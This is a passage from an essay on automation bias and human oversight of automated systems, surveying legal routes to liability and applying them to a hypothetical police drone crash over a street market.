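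Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main part of the experiment, the suggestion was wrong for 12 of 40 images. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose correctly 82% of the time when the suggestion was right but only 46% when it was wrong, even though they faced no emergency like a drone about to crash.

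A short course on AI could make a supervisor more trusting of it before making her better at finding its errors. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn reported an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, some with advice from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, though, so trained officers with lives at stake might behave differently.

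In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people can't do what most of them require. He also thinks the policies do harm by letting an agency buy a flawed system on the grounds that a human will catch its mistakes, and then blame the human. He would instead make agencies show, before they use an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the planned oversight works, and then submit their case to public review.

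The best defence of requiring human sign-off is that even an imperfect check helps. A dispatcher who overrules software in a third of the cases where it is wrong helps patients, and a person who must sign a decision can explain it to those it affects. Abolishing the requirement would remove these benefits without improving the software. This argument is strong in a dispatch centre, where a person can take a minute to recall an ambulance, but weak where a veto would have to arrive within 4 seconds.

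Green's demand for evidence is still justified despite the reply, and agencies could meet it fairly cheaply. An agency could insert 20 realistic faults into simulated shifts without telling the supervisors when to expect them. If the supervisors caught 6, the agency could estimate that they catch about 30% of such faults, and probably between 12% and 54%. That estimate is rough, but much better than assuming 100%. The test would also show what it means in practice for people to "effectively oversee" a system, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires.

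### What the law offers

Negligence is the most general legal basis for a claim. The injured person must usually show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to act as a reasonable person would have, and so caused the injury. When a machine has stayed within its limits, a court can ask whether the limits themselves were reasonable, so people who were nowhere near the accident can be held liable. But the injured person normally has to prove the case, and the evidence is on the defendant's computers.

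In war, the doctrine of command responsibility requires commanders to prevent and punish breaches by their subordinates, under Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. A superior can be responsible for a breach if she knew about it, or had enough information to foresee it, and did not take the steps open to her. The doctrine fits machines awkwardly because it requires a subordinate who commits a wrong, and a drone can't commit a crime. A commander who sends out a drone she knows to be unreliable is better described as responsible for her own decision to use it.

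It is hard to specify what a careful commander should do in the time available. A 2026 opinion article on The Cove, a site for professional discussion in the Australian Army, describes an officer who has 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by an ally's software, and whose legal adviser has 30 seconds. The law still requires the officer to distinguish military from civilian targets, weigh the harm to civilians and take precautions, but the article argues that no published Australian doctrine explains how to do this with a recommendation he can't audit. It proposes that units record which model produced each recommendation, the model's confidence level, how people verified the recommendation and whether anyone doubted the model's training data. Such records would help an honest officer as much as an investigator, because they would show what he could have known when he made the decision.

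Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, an injured person must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume one when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. A manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update as well as for the original software.

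Matthias deliberately treated moral and legal responsibility together, but the directive shows why it helps to separate them. A company can owe compensation for a machine that nobody could fully control, just as an employer can owe it for an employee's mistake. This closes much of the gap for victims who need money, but does less for those who want to know who was to blame.

### A helicopter, a market and a drone

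Suppose a police drone is flying to a burglary in a European city in 2028. An air ambulance takes off without warning and crosses its path. The drone's software may avoid other aircraft without human approval, provided the drone stays inside the city boundary and at least 12 metres above the ground. It finds two safe ways round the helicopter. One follows the river and adds eight seconds to the flight, and the other crosses a street market at a height of 14 metres. The software picks the market route because it is quicker. Six seconds later, the drone hits a cable strung with festival lights, falls and breaks a man's collarbone.

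The helicopter is safe, and the drone obeyed every limit. The supervisor, who was overseeing six drones, saw the alert after three seconds and would have needed 13 seconds in all to respond. Two earlier flights had also taken detours over crowds, and nobody at the police force had followed up on them. The 12-metre minimum came from a template for flights over industrial sites.

| Claim against | What the injured man would have to show | Records he would need |
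|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | She could have prevented the crash and carelessly didn't | Times of the alert and her commands, a copy of her screen, the number of drones she was watching |
| Police force | It ignored a risk that a reasonable force would have reduced | Reports of the earlier detours, staffing decisions, tests of how well supervisors intervene |
| Manufacturer | The drone was less safe than people are entitled to expect | Software version, sensor data, the routes considered and their scores, test results |
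| Author of the limits | A careful author would have protected crowds | Dated versions of the limits, the source of each number, the name of whoever approved them |

The claim against the supervisor is the weakest. Even if she had been looking at her phone, it would have made no difference, because an attentive supervisor would also have been too late. She could be at fault for something earlier, such as seeing the two previous detours and not reporting them. The log protects her more than anyone else, because without the times of the alert and her commands, a court would know only that she was on duty and didn't press stop. In many European countries, the law would direct the claim at her employer anyway.

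The police force is in a much worse position. It had warning from two earlier flights and could have drawn a no-fly zone around the market in a few minutes. It might argue that avoiding an air ambulance justified some risk to people on the ground. That is a good defence for leaving the original route but not for crossing the market, since sending the drone over the river would have been just as safe for the helicopter. A US agency flying under the proposed Part 108 would face a similar question, because the rule would make the organisation responsible for the flight.

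The manufacturer shouldn't be excused just because the drone respected the limits its customer had set, though it would probably argue this. Engineers could easily foresee that a police drone would fly over people, yet their software counted an eight-second delay against a route but not a crowd beneath it. The man's lawyers can make this argument only if the drone saved the routes it rejected. If it recorded only the route it flew, flying over the market could look like the only way to avoid the helicopter.

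If the drone overwrites its log after 30 days and the man finds a lawyer after 60, the scores will be gone. The directive gives the manufacturer a reason to keep them, because a court may presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence it has. But if the only copy was on a police computer, the directive puts pressure on a company that doesn't have the data. The contract between the police and the manufacturer should require one of them to save the data as soon as a drone crashes.

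The person who wrote the limits is the easiest to overlook. If she worked for the police, the force would normally answer for her mistake. If a consultant sold the template, the man could sue the consultant, who would ask why the police had used rules for industrial sites in a city centre. If the manufacturer supplied the template with the drone, a court might treat it as part of the product. An unsigned, undated template could have come from the police, a consultant or the manufacturer.

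If the man's loss is €40,000 and the drone was defective, the directive lets him recover the full amount from the manufacturer, even if the police were also at fault. The manufacturer can then try to recover a share from the police under national law. If a court found the police 60% at fault, that share would be €24,000.

Now suppose a second helicopter had been flying along the river, so the market was the only way out. Suppose also that the author had chosen the height carefully, there had been no earlier detours, and workers had put up the cable an hour before. The drone would then have done what a good pilot would do. Nobody would deserve blame, but people looking for a culprit would probably blame the supervisor.

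The man would still have a broken collarbone, and it seems unfair to make him pay for a flight that protected other people. Germany and Britain already hold an aircraft's keeper or owner liable for harm to people on the ground without proof of fault. This kind of rule gets money to the victim quickly and charges it to someone who chose to fly. But an insurer may settle the claim before anyone has reviewed the limits. If nobody reviews them, the same 12-metre minimum will apply the next time a drone flies on market day.
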